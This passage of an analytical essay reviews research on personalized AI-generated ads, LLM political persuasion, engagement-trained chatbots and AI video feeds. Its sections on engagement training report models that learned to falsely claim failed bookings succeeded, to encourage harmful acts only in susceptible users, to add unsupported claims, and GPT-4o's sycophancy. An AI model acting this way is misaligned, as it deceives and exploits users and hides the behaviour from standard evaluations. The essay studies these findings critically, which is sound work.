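Matching ads to a viewer's personality doesn't work for every trait. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, people rated products higher when generated ads matched their openness (4.14 compared with 3.71), but matching ads to neuroticism made no significant difference. When matching does help, warning people may not be enough to protect them. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings in three studies and found that personality-targeted political ads kept their advantage.

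The iPhone experiments compared an ad for extraverts with an ad for introverts, rather than with a good ad for everyone. In the shop example, matched ads raise interest by 6 points and mismatched ads by 3. That 3-point difference is three times the 1-point gain from using matched ads instead of the best single ad.

### Political messages with a fairer comparison

In a study published in 2023, Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared tailored ads with the best single ad. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, over 23,000 people either watched one of many video ads about an immigration bill or universal basic income, or were in a control group. The team used their answers to train a model of which ads worked on whom. They then assigned another 5,000 people to a control group, a random ad, the ad that did best overall, or the ad the model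 chose for them.

Choosing ads by one viewer characteristic, such as party, could be 70% more persuasive than showing everyone the best single ad. Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing further. The benefit varied a lot between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment, which tested a less common kind of campaign. All the ads already existed, so the gains came from selection.

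Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested generation by having GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four issues. Some of the 8,587 American participants read a message written using one to nine of their own traits, such as age, occupation and party. Others read a message based on incorrect traits or one written without any personal data. The table gives the persuasion effects in percentage points.

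| Issue | Correct traits | Incorrect traits | No traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 4.2 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

On NATO, the generic message did better than both the messages tailored to correct traits and those tailored to incorrect ones. A study that compared only correct with incorrect traits would have found a large benefit from tailoring. On average, the tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than the generic ones. The difference was not significant, but the P value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −3.6 to +0.8, so a large benefit from this kind of tailoring is unlikely. Using nine traits was no better than using one.

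Tailoring may have made the message fit the reader better but weakened the argument for everyone. A message that dwells on a reader's occupation has less space for the strongest general case. Hackenburg and Margetts also suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what a group believes, or reduce its members to a stereotype that many of them find off-putting. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that their result doesn't prove that tailoring fails, since they tested only one model and one way of prompting it. Argyle and colleagues also found that customized messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

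### Conversations with personal data

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the figure people most often quote in favor of tailoring. In short online debates, 900 people argued against GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information had 81.2% higher odds of moving participants toward its side than a human opponent without it.

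That figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, wrongly attributes all of it to personalization. Without personal data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a human's, which was not a significant difference. The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data, which the original paper reported as significant (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrects an error in that calculation and puts the advantage at 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). That range includes both no benefit and a very large one. Human debaters had no measurable benefit from the data.

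The levers study measured the effect of tailoring much more precisely. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: giving the chatbot the person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations that included such data, and having a reward model use the data when choosing replies. The second and third methods also used nine other facts, including age, party and how much the person trusted AI. Together, the methods added 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), making the average conversation about 5% more persuasive.

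### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement about tailoring comes from what the tailored message is compared with. Tailoring looks most effective when compared with a message meant for the wrong person, and less effective when compared with a good general message. Salvi and colleagues' best-known figure even compares two different kinds of persuader.

It also matters where the information about fit comes from. Tappin's team had measured how thousands of people responded to each ad, while GPT-4 had to infer what would appeal to someone from a list of traits. This may explain why tailoring helped so much when choosing among existing ads but not when writing new ones. A generator trained on measured responses might do better. Demographic traits may also predict fit poorly, since two people of the same age and party can hold an opinion for different reasons.

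Even a chatbot without personal data can tailor its arguments to what the person writes during a conversation. The levers study therefore measured what advance data added beyond what the chatbot learned from the conversation. A single message can't adapt this way, so advance data should help it more, but Hackenburg and Margetts found no sign of this.

Studies also measure different outcomes. According to Simchon and colleagues, a meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people say a message is and their attitudes or intentions. Ratings can therefore easily rise without a change of opinion. For this reason, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which studies chatbots that adapt to physiological signals, treats ratings and opinion change as separate outcomes.

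### Tailored ads in the field

*Frontiers: Generative AI and Personalized Video Advertisements* (Kapoor and Kumar, 2025) reports the largest published gain from a generated, personalized ad. Its field experiment on WhatsApp randomly assigned 21,328 customers of an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products to one of three ads: a generated personalized video, a personalized image, or a generic video. In the personalized video, an avatar of the brand's ambassador greeted the customer by name and gave a message based on their purchase history. Someone who had bought dishwashing liquid, for example, heard about a new range of cleaner sheets. The click-through rate for the personalized video was 6.5 percentage points higher than for the generic video and 9.4 points higher than for the personalized image, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized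 Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (2025).

Since both videos used the same medium, the 6.5 points are the better estimate of what personalization added. But the generic video carried a general brand message, while the personalized one could suggest a specific product or invite a lapsed customer back. The personalized video also had the novelty of a familiar face speaking the customer's name, and each customer got only one ad. To isolate the effect of matching the suggestion to the customer, the retailer would have had to send some people a video with their own name but a suggestion meant for someone else. The marketing team controlled the scripts, so the AI mainly made production cheaper and didn't search for better messages.

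*Generative AI in Email Marketing* (2025) reports field experiments with over a million users of a video game company. Emails that AI had revised got up to 20% more clicks, but that figure does not apply to the personalized emails.

ByteDance used click histories instead of questionnaires in *HLLM-Creator* (Chen, Ran and colleagues, 2025), a system for search ads on Douyin. One model turns the ads a user has clicked on into a list of numbers, and the software groups users with similar numbers. Another model then writes a new ad title for each group likely to want the product, emphasizing the selling points that should interest that group. In a live test, the system raised Adss, a ByteDance advertising metric, by 0.476%.

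Chen and colleagues acknowledge that titles with invented claims might fit users better, but they filter such titles out. A product has only so many true selling points, which limits how far an honest ad can be tailored.

Amazon reports a larger gain, a 7.2% higher return on ad spend (the revenue credited to ads divided by their cost), for ads with changeable parts across its whole ad-buying platform. Articles about this kind of advertising cite the figure, and *Explaining hyper-personalization* (Rijo, 2026) traces it to Amazon's internal data from August 2025. Those data predate Amazon's Dynamic TV Creative, announced in May 2026, which uses shopping, browsing and streaming records to estimate how close a viewer is to buying a product, then changes the ad's picture, headline, product details and button. Amazon had published no results for the TV version. Because Amazon sells the service,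 decides which sales to credit to an ad, and gives no margin of error, the 7.2% figure is best read as a company's claim that tailoring helps a little.

### One item for each viewer

Tailoring to each viewer adds something only if an item made for one person beats an item made for a small group of similar people. The evidence suggests most of the benefit comes from the first rough division of the audience. Tailoring to one characteristic worked as well as tailoring to four in the study by Tappin and colleagues, and one trait worked as well as nine in the experiment with GPT-4. Even when Gu and colleagues generated images for individual people's brains, those images beat the group's images in one face region but not in the one they were designed for.

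It is also hard to learn what fits one person. Suppose a viewer clicks on 1.5% of ads in one style and 2.25% in another. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a platform would need to show that viewer about 5,000 ads in each style, which would take over six months at 50 ads a day. Video feeds provide much more informative feedback. Detecting the difference between completion rates of 50% and 60% takes just under 400 videos of each kind, or about eight days for someone who watches 100 a day. A platform can speed this up by using data from similar viewers, but it then learns more about the group than about the person.

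The case for tailoring items to individual viewers is therefore strongest in entertainment, because tastes differ widely and feedback arrives quickly. But recommenders already serve those tastes by selecting from an enormous pool, and Kuaishou's gain of about 1% over that kind of selection came from videos that could each be shown to many users.

Kapoor and Kumar estimated that 10,000 personalized videos would cost just under $10,000 once the avatar existed, or about $1 each. That is roughly 1,000 times what a single view earns at $1 per thousand views. A retailer can recover the cost of a video from one sale, but a feed needs many viewers for each video or much cheaper generation. For now, the claim that generation gains most from making a separate item for each viewer is unproven, and tailoring to small groups looks like the better investment.

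### Data that experiments haven't used

Researchers are moving beyond questionnaires. *Tailored to you* (2026) follows people over time and, in one condition, lets the model draw on their earlier chats. *Design Your Ad* (2026) generates ad images and text from a user's history and checks how well they match the ads the user clicked on. Because that check favors ads similar to those, it can't show whether a new kind of ad would work better.

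Platforms hold much more detailed records. They can log exactly when a viewer swipes away from a video, which part the viewer replays, how long the viewer lingers on a post without ever liking it, and how these habits change late at night. No published experiment appears to have used such records to generate content for individuals and then compared that content with equally well-made content for everyone.

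The most valuable data may come from platforms' own A/B tests. The fit term can be estimated only when versions are randomly assigned and the same person, or similar people, respond to different ones. A heavy user might take part in hundreds of these tests over several years. Political campaigns have nothing comparable, because they rarely find out how a voter responded. David Rand, one of Tappin's co-authors, told MIT News that a company selling products can learn from purchases and keep improving its targeting.

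Platforms may also know when a person is easiest to influence. Simchon and colleagues cite a report that Facebook had technology to identify teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" or "insecure", although the company apparently never offered it to advertisers. Personality questionnaires measure lasting traits, so experiments based on them can't show how much a system would gain by targeting people at weak moments. In the choice experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, an adversary steered people just by timing their rewards. A feed that timed its content this way could strengthen the impulsive pull even if the content suited the viewer no better.

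## Does optimizing for engagement teach manipulation?

A model trained on clicks may learn to win more of them by writing clearer and more relevant text, or by exploiting its readers. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that exploits vulnerabilities or conceals its purpose, and separates it from persuasion because people can benefit from changing their minds for good reasons. Training can produce manipulation even if nobody intends it. If false claims win more clicks and nothing penalizes them, training makes them more common.

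### Tests that separate exploits from value

Suppose a shop tests a kettle ad that says "only three left", and the click-through rate rises from 1.5% to 1.8%. The simplest test for manipulation is whether the ad is accurate. If the shop has 3,000 kettles in stock, it's false. The shop could also measure regret by comparing how many kettles people return after seeing each ad. It could show people both ads and ask which they would rather see, which tests what they choose on reflection. Or it could tell a random half of viewers that there are plenty of kettles. If the extra clicks disappear in that half, they depended on people not knowing that.

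Each test misses some exploits. An accurate ad can still frighten people into buying something they don't need. People who give up on an app in disgust rarely answer its surveys. An effect can survive disclosure without being good for anyone, because a viewer may recognize bait and watch anyway. Personality-matched political ads kept their advantage when Carrella and colleagues warned people about them. The disclosure also has to reveal the tactic, because an "AI-generated" label alone can put people off an honest ad.

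Researchers have applied the reflection test to ranked feeds. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 806 Twitter users saw the top ten tweets from their engagement-ranked feed and ten from a chronological one, in shuffled order, and rated whether they wanted to see tweets like them. They were less keen on the political tweets from the engagement-ranked feed than on those from the chronological feed, and the engagement-ranked ones expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, and the results resembled an engagement-maximizing feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. People may choose more virtuous feeds in a study than they would want in daily life, but that alone is unlikely to explain such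 a large gap.

### Models trained to win an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether competition for an audience makes a model's writing less honest. It used two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with about 8 billion parameters. They wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories, and were told to stay faithful to the source. For each source, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write the winning version. In the more successful of two training methods, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

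The table gives the results for that method. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model. GPT-4o judged how many texts had each problem.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Unsupported claims, before and after | Other problem, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | Populist language: 23.0% → 25.0% |
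| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | Populist language: 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | Encouraging unsafe acts: 1.6% → 1.9% |

The paper's summary gives more dramatic figures, such as a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media with 188.6% more disinformation, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8%. It also pairs a 6.3% gain for sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain for elections with 22.3% more disinformation. The sales and election pairs each combine results from different training runs.

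"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. The judge looked for numbers that weren't in the source, so a true statistic from elsewhere would count as disinformation. In one clear error, a trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78.

These figures limit how much of the gain could have come from deception. Llama's sales pitches won 5.9 points more often after training, while the share with misrepresentations rose by 0.3 points. Even if every added misrepresentation had turned a loss into a win, deception would explain only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. Unless the judge missed most of the deception, Llama mainly learned to write pitches that the audience liked better for other reasons. The 0.3-point rise is also smaller than the variation between the judge's three runs on the untrained model, which gave rates from 1.8% to 2.5%. Qwen's social media posts are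 more worrying, because the added numbers could account for up to 3.1 of the 7.5 points gained.

GPT-4o mini played every member of the audience, using short descriptions of characters, some of them from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Unlike real shoppers, simulated ones can't discover that a watch case described as silicone is made of something else, return it and leave a bad review, which might discourage some deception. When El and Zou instead described audience members by age, income and similar facts, misrepresentation and populist language still rose. However, unsupported numbers in campaign statements didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

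The sales gain carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The choices came from 38 participants judging 49 products, so they are less independent than the reported p-value assumes. El and Zou ran no human test for elections or social media, and the participants never found out whether the product descriptions were true.

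### Learning which users to mislead

A year earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a trip and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users in a therapy-like chat described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. The model had started with ordinary safety training, yet it learned such behavior within a few rounds.

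Most real users wouldn't reward a therapy chatbot for recommending drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible and gave the chatbot some background on each user. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in the susceptible users and kept giving the others appropriate advice. This happened even when the background didn't explicitly describe a user as gullible.

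A made-up example shows why training favors this. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. A responsible answer earns a thumbs-up from 60% of all users, while an encouraging one earns it from 90% of susceptible users and 20% of the rest. Encouraging everybody would cut approval to about 21%, but encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it to 60.6%. An A/B test would need about 100,000 ratings in each group to detect a change that small reliably, and the change would then show up as an improvement.

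Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between the model that targeted 2% of users and the original. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behavior from exploitable feedback. But the researchers designed some of the simulated users to be pleased by harmful answers. The experiment shows that training can produce a model that identifies such users and treats them differently. It doesn't show how many real users are like this or how strongly their ratings would reward harm.

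### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used real users' approval in training an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

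The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

OpenAI's tests failed much as Williams and colleagues had warned. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive user data. The company later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good.

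The model was optimized for approval more than for time spent, and OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that the model singled out vulnerable users. Still, the deployed model did well on OpenAI's user metrics, and OpenAI then judged it bad for those users.

### Chatbots trained on real reactions

Meta has published two detailed accounts of training chatbots on how people respond. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji from users. About one reply in 1,000 gets one. They combined this model with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%.

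The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It also started saying goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" had earned twice as many hearts as average. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. This was overoptimization but hardly manipulation, and it might even have made people chat less. More troublingly, the heart model gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely reward a chatbot for turning them down.

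The other project aimed directly at engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Human annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Another model, trained on real chats, predicted whether the user would write back within ten minutes and helped choose training examples. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much those users engaged.

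Version 12 was the exception. The reward model trained on users' chats scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that training has gone too far.

That limit protects Meta from its reward model's mistakes, but it wouldn't stop the chatbot from learning a tactic that really did keep people chatting, even if they later regretted it. The main metrics that Nie and colleagues list cover problems such as preachy tone, repetitive phrases and needless refusals, and none measures regret or dependence. The engagement gains could therefore come from more enjoyable conversations, more manipulative tactics or both.

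### When people prefer the sycophant

Asking people what they want may not solve the problem for chatbots. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again, even though the flattery could impair their judgment. A company that trains its models on trust or return visits would therefore reward sycophancy.

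*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 participants in total, one of which followed people for three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, users of a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. Yet when people could choose between response styles, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because of the quality of its advice.

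The choice test and the later-outcomes test give opposite results here. I would trust the outcomes more, since people choosing a style can't know what three weeks of it will do to them. But being less satisfied with friends isn't the same as regretting using the AI, and someone with unkind friends might be right to be less satisfied.

Longer-term evidence is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used companion chatbots more intensively, and kept doing so, later had slightly lower well-being (associations between −0.02 and −0.03). The study didn't assign anybody to use a companion, so the association may exist because lonelier people kept using one.

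### What a better objective costs

Companies can change what they reward by penalizing false claims, limiting the weight given to approval, or training on satisfaction measured weeks later. Defenders of engagement training argue that this would remove much of the harm, and a few experiments have measured the downsides of these changes.

The heart experiment shows the clearest trade-off for a chatbot. With the smaller weight on hearts, the gain in heart reactions was about two thirds smaller than with the larger weight. But helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, fell by 4% instead of 16%, and Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes. These figures measure approval, and the trade-off could be different for time spent. In ad writing, Baidu's rewards for accuracy, relevance and variety cut predicted conversions by more than half, yet the full system still beat the company's older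 ad writers in live use.

Constraints can also fail. Williams and colleagues made safety examples up to 75% of the training data, but the therapy chatbot remained harmful even though it scored better on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter blocked one tactic, but users still gave low ratings to an honest error message.

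Longer-term measures address that more directly, because a traveler with no ticket will eventually find out. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, are much harder to predict from a single reply. Retention is also a poor measure of satisfaction, because people who have become dependent on a chatbot keep coming back too.

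*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured how changing the ranking of feeds affected use over six months, during and after the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension gave 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives, which favored constructive posts, posts with appeal across party lines, or reliable news. On average, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

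So a platform can change its objective without people using it much less, at least on desktop computers, where the extension worked. The benefit was also small. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being didn't measurably change. The experiment also couldn't change what creators posted. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary by the research team, argues that journalists and politicians might adapt their content if a whole platform switched, which would add to the effect.

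None of the five alternatives aimed to remove attention exploits. Ranking by what users say they want comes closer, but it has side effects. In the Twitter study, re-sorting each person's roughly 20 tweets this way made the feed less angry and less partisan, but partisanship fell mostly because posts from the other political side were dropped. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. The young adults who arranged their own news feeds kept a similar amount of opposing content, so losing it isn't inevitable.

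*Compass* (2026) asks for these preferences while people use a video feed. Viewers record what they want more of and what they want to avoid, and the software filters out the latter. Its field study tracks how much of each person's watch time goes to videos that match their stated wishes. A platform could report this measure next to total watch time.

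## Has generated content held attention in real feeds?

In September 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed made up entirely of AI-generated clips. Meta put its feed, Vibes, inside the Meta AI app, and OpenAI built a separate app, Sora, around its video model Sora 2. A year earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said he expected AI-made posts to fill feeds as friends' posts and then influencers' posts had done, as Hays (2024) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says a lot more AI generated content is coming*. Sora lost most of its users within weeks of their first visit and closed after seven months. If generation makes a feed much harder to put down, as Karpathy predicted, both apps should have kept their users.

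### The rise and fall of Sora

Sora was invitation-only at launch but topped Apple's US chart within three days, according to Dailey, in *OpenAI’s Sora now sits at #71 in the US App Store*. *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (Axios, 2026) reports that it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. It came to Android in November and, by one estimate, passed a million daily users that month. Monthly downloads fell from more than three million in November to about 1.1 million in February, according to data cited by IBTimes UK.

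The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated how well the app retained the people who installed it. The table combines figures from Moore and Moore's *State of Consumer AI 2025* (2025), Dailey, and Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026).

| Measure | Sora | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Users still active 30 days after installing | Under 8% | Over 30% for top consumer apps |
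| Time per user per day, December 2025 | 13 minutes | 90 minutes on TikTok |
| Monthly users, March 2026 | 4.7 million | 7.8 million for Kling |

The first two comparisons are harsh because they set a new app against the most successful ones in the world. TikTok has also had years to learn its users' tastes. Kling is a fairer comparison because it is closer to Sora in age, but it is mainly a tool for making videos. Moore and Moore, investors at Andreessen Horowitz, likewise judged Sora a success as a creative tool and a disappointment as a social app.

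OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app and website shut down on April 26, and developers' access was set to end on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. By October the company was planning to bring Sora back in some form, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*.

Sora's running cost explains its closure at least as well as boredom does. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the app fell from about a million users to 500,000 while costing about $1 million a day. OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding and business products. At 500,000 users, the cost is $2 per user per day. Someone who watches ten-second clips for 13 minutes sees 78 of them, which would earn about 8 cents at $1 per thousand views. On those assumptions, Sora cost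 about 25 times what advertising could have brought in. Newport had pointed out early on, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, that TikTok is so much cheaper to run that it can pay its creators.

### Vibes without numbers

Much less is known about Vibes. In October 2025, Meta said that retention was rising and that people had made over 20 billion images, according to Particle.news' *Meta Pivots Facebook and Instagram Feeds to AI-Generated Content*. But retention can rise from a very low level, and the image count doesn't show whether anybody looked at the images. Sensor Tower estimated that the Meta AI app had 4.2 million daily users and 26.6 million monthly users by December. The app is also a chatbot, so some users may never have opened the video feed.

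In February 2026, Meta started testing a separate Vibes app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). Social Media Today reported that the first version went to Brazil and Mexico. Meta cited "strong early traction" as the reason for the separate app, but TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos* reports that it declined to give specific figures. Vibes outlasted Sora, but this may only mean that Meta was more willing to pay for it.

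Zuckerberg still has ambitious plans for generated content. On an earnings call in July 2026, he told investors that Meta's new image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to its apps (Meta, 2026).

### Neither app made videos for one viewer

Both feeds worked much like TikTok, except that users generated clips instead of filming them. On Sora, a user typed a prompt, waited minutes for a clip and posted it. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that free users could make about five ten-second clips a day. A recommender then chose among the posted clips. The search for content that held attention therefore worked as it had before, with users in the place of creators, and those users did most of any learning about what viewers liked.

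OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) also states that the company was not optimizing for time spent, and describes a feed that favored people the user followed and clips likely to inspire the user's own videos. At the launch, the company named doomscrolling, addiction and "sloptimized feeds" among its worries (O'Brien, 2025, *OpenAI says it’s worried about ‘doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and … sloptimized feeds’*). A company's account of its own motives deserves some suspicion, but if this one is even roughly true, Sora tested whether people enjoy watching each other's AI clips and did not test Karpathy's proposal of a generator trained on watch time.

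No publicly described video feed appears to make each clip for a single viewer and then use that viewer's reaction to make the next. Kuaishou comes closest, but it can show many users the same stored ad. Speed is one obstacle. A person who watches ten-second clips on TikTok for 90 minutes sees 540 of them, and a system that needs three minutes per clip would take 27 hours to make them one after another. It could run many generators at once, but then it would have to start most clips before the viewer had reacted to the previous ones.

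Text can be generated quickly and cheaply enough to write for one person at a time. ChatGPT's Pulse feature writes each user a daily briefing, though Moore and Moore judged in December 2025 that neither Pulse nor OpenAI's other new features inside ChatGPT had broken through in usage or retention. Ordinary chatbots already generate every reply in response to what the user just wrote, and people return to them often. About 36% of ChatGPT's monthly users opened it on a given day, while the figures for Sora in early 2026 suggest about 11%, if the Journal's 500,000 users were daily ones. Much of ChatGPT's retention surely comes from helping people get work done. The AI characters that Meta trained for engagement are closer to what Karpathy had in mind, and successive versions held users for longer.

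### AI clips among human ones

AI-made videos have done better in ordinary feeds, where they compete with everything else. The Sora app published no viewing totals, but accounts that reposted its clips on Instagram and YouTube drew millions of views, according to Sherwood News. The same article reports that four of YouTube's top ten channels in the summer of 2025 were wholly AI-generated. The ranking is presumably by recent growth, since people and media companies run the channels with the most subscribers.

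For its *AI Slop Report* (2025), Kapwing, which sells AI video-editing tools, tried to measure the share of items in a feed that are AI-generated. It opened a new YouTube account, classified the first 500 Shorts that appeared, and found that 104 of them (21%) were made by AI. Because a new account has no history, this result reflects what YouTube shows a new user and may be far from what a regular user sees.

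Kapwing also looked at the 100 most popular channels in each country, about 15,000 in all, and found 278 that posted only low-quality AI video. Together they had 63 billion views. YouTube said in June 2025 that Shorts averaged 200 billion views a day, so the all-time total for those channels equals about eight hours of Shorts views at that rate. Most AI-made video is probably on smaller channels or mixed with human work, so its true share of views must be higher, but nobody outside YouTube can say by how much.

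AI's share of the items in a feed doesn't show how much attention those items get, which is better measured by its share of views. If AI makes 20% of the items and gets 10% of the views, the average AI item gets 0.10/0.20 = 0.5 times the overall average, while the average human item gets 0.90/0.80 = 1.125 times, so the AI items do less than half as well. AI's share of items can rise simply because production got cheaper. To show that generated content attracts more attention per item, its share of views would have to exceed its share of items, and even then the recommender might have favored it for other reasons.

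Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein, in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (2024), found that a post with an unlabeled AI image was among Facebook's 20 most viewed in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views. This single case shows that an AI image can reach a huge audience, but not how often that happens, because a ranking of the most viewed posts leaves out the ones that failed.

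TikTok said in November 2025 that it had labeled more than 1.3 billion videos as AI-made, a count that excludes any that its detectors and users didn't flag. It also announced a slider that lets people ask for more or less AI content. If TikTok published how people set the slider and how their viewing time changed, the data would allow a rare comparison between what people say they want and what holds their attention. In July 2025, YouTube clarified that mass-produced, repetitive videos can't earn advertising revenue, though creators may still use AI.

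### Meta's ad tools

Advertising has moved further. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Meta aimed to automate the whole advertising process by the end of 2026, so that an advertiser could supply a product image and a budget and AI would do the rest.

The tools that Meta launched in June 2026 do a good part of that, from writing the text to producing and testing several versions of an ad. The advertiser still supplies the product and the money, and chooses among the versions before they run. That choice limits the search, because advertisers can refuse an ad that would get clicks but embarrass them. If a shop owner accepts every suggestion, that limit disappears even though the software hasn't changed.

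Automated testing picks a winner from one batch, and it becomes directed search only when the results shape the next batch. At Meta's scale, advertisers might collectively cause this without planning to, because each retraining of AdLlama on recent click records would include many ads that earlier versions of the model wrote.

Meta's revenue can't show how well any of this works. It rose by 26% to $51.24 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and the company partly credited AI. But "AI" includes better ranking and targeting, and revenue also depends on how many people use the apps and how much advertisers have to spend. AdLlama's 6.7% gain in a randomized test is better evidence about generated text.

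### Influence campaigns

Propagandists have an even stronger motive to look for easy attention, and they don't worry about protecting a brand. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Iranian operators used AI to write social media comments, which appeared to draw little attention, according to OpenAI. They also invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

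The Russian operators set up a research center in Latin America as a front, staffed by local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They also used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

The same kind of model helped with all of this, so the quality of the writing is unlikely to explain why the comments got little attention while some of the forgeries spread. The forgeries appeared to come from a plausible institution and told a story that other people wanted to repeat. But OpenAI's account covers only the campaigns it caught, and it judges their reach from outside. Campaigns that used another company's model or hid better would be missing.

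### What Sora's failure rules out

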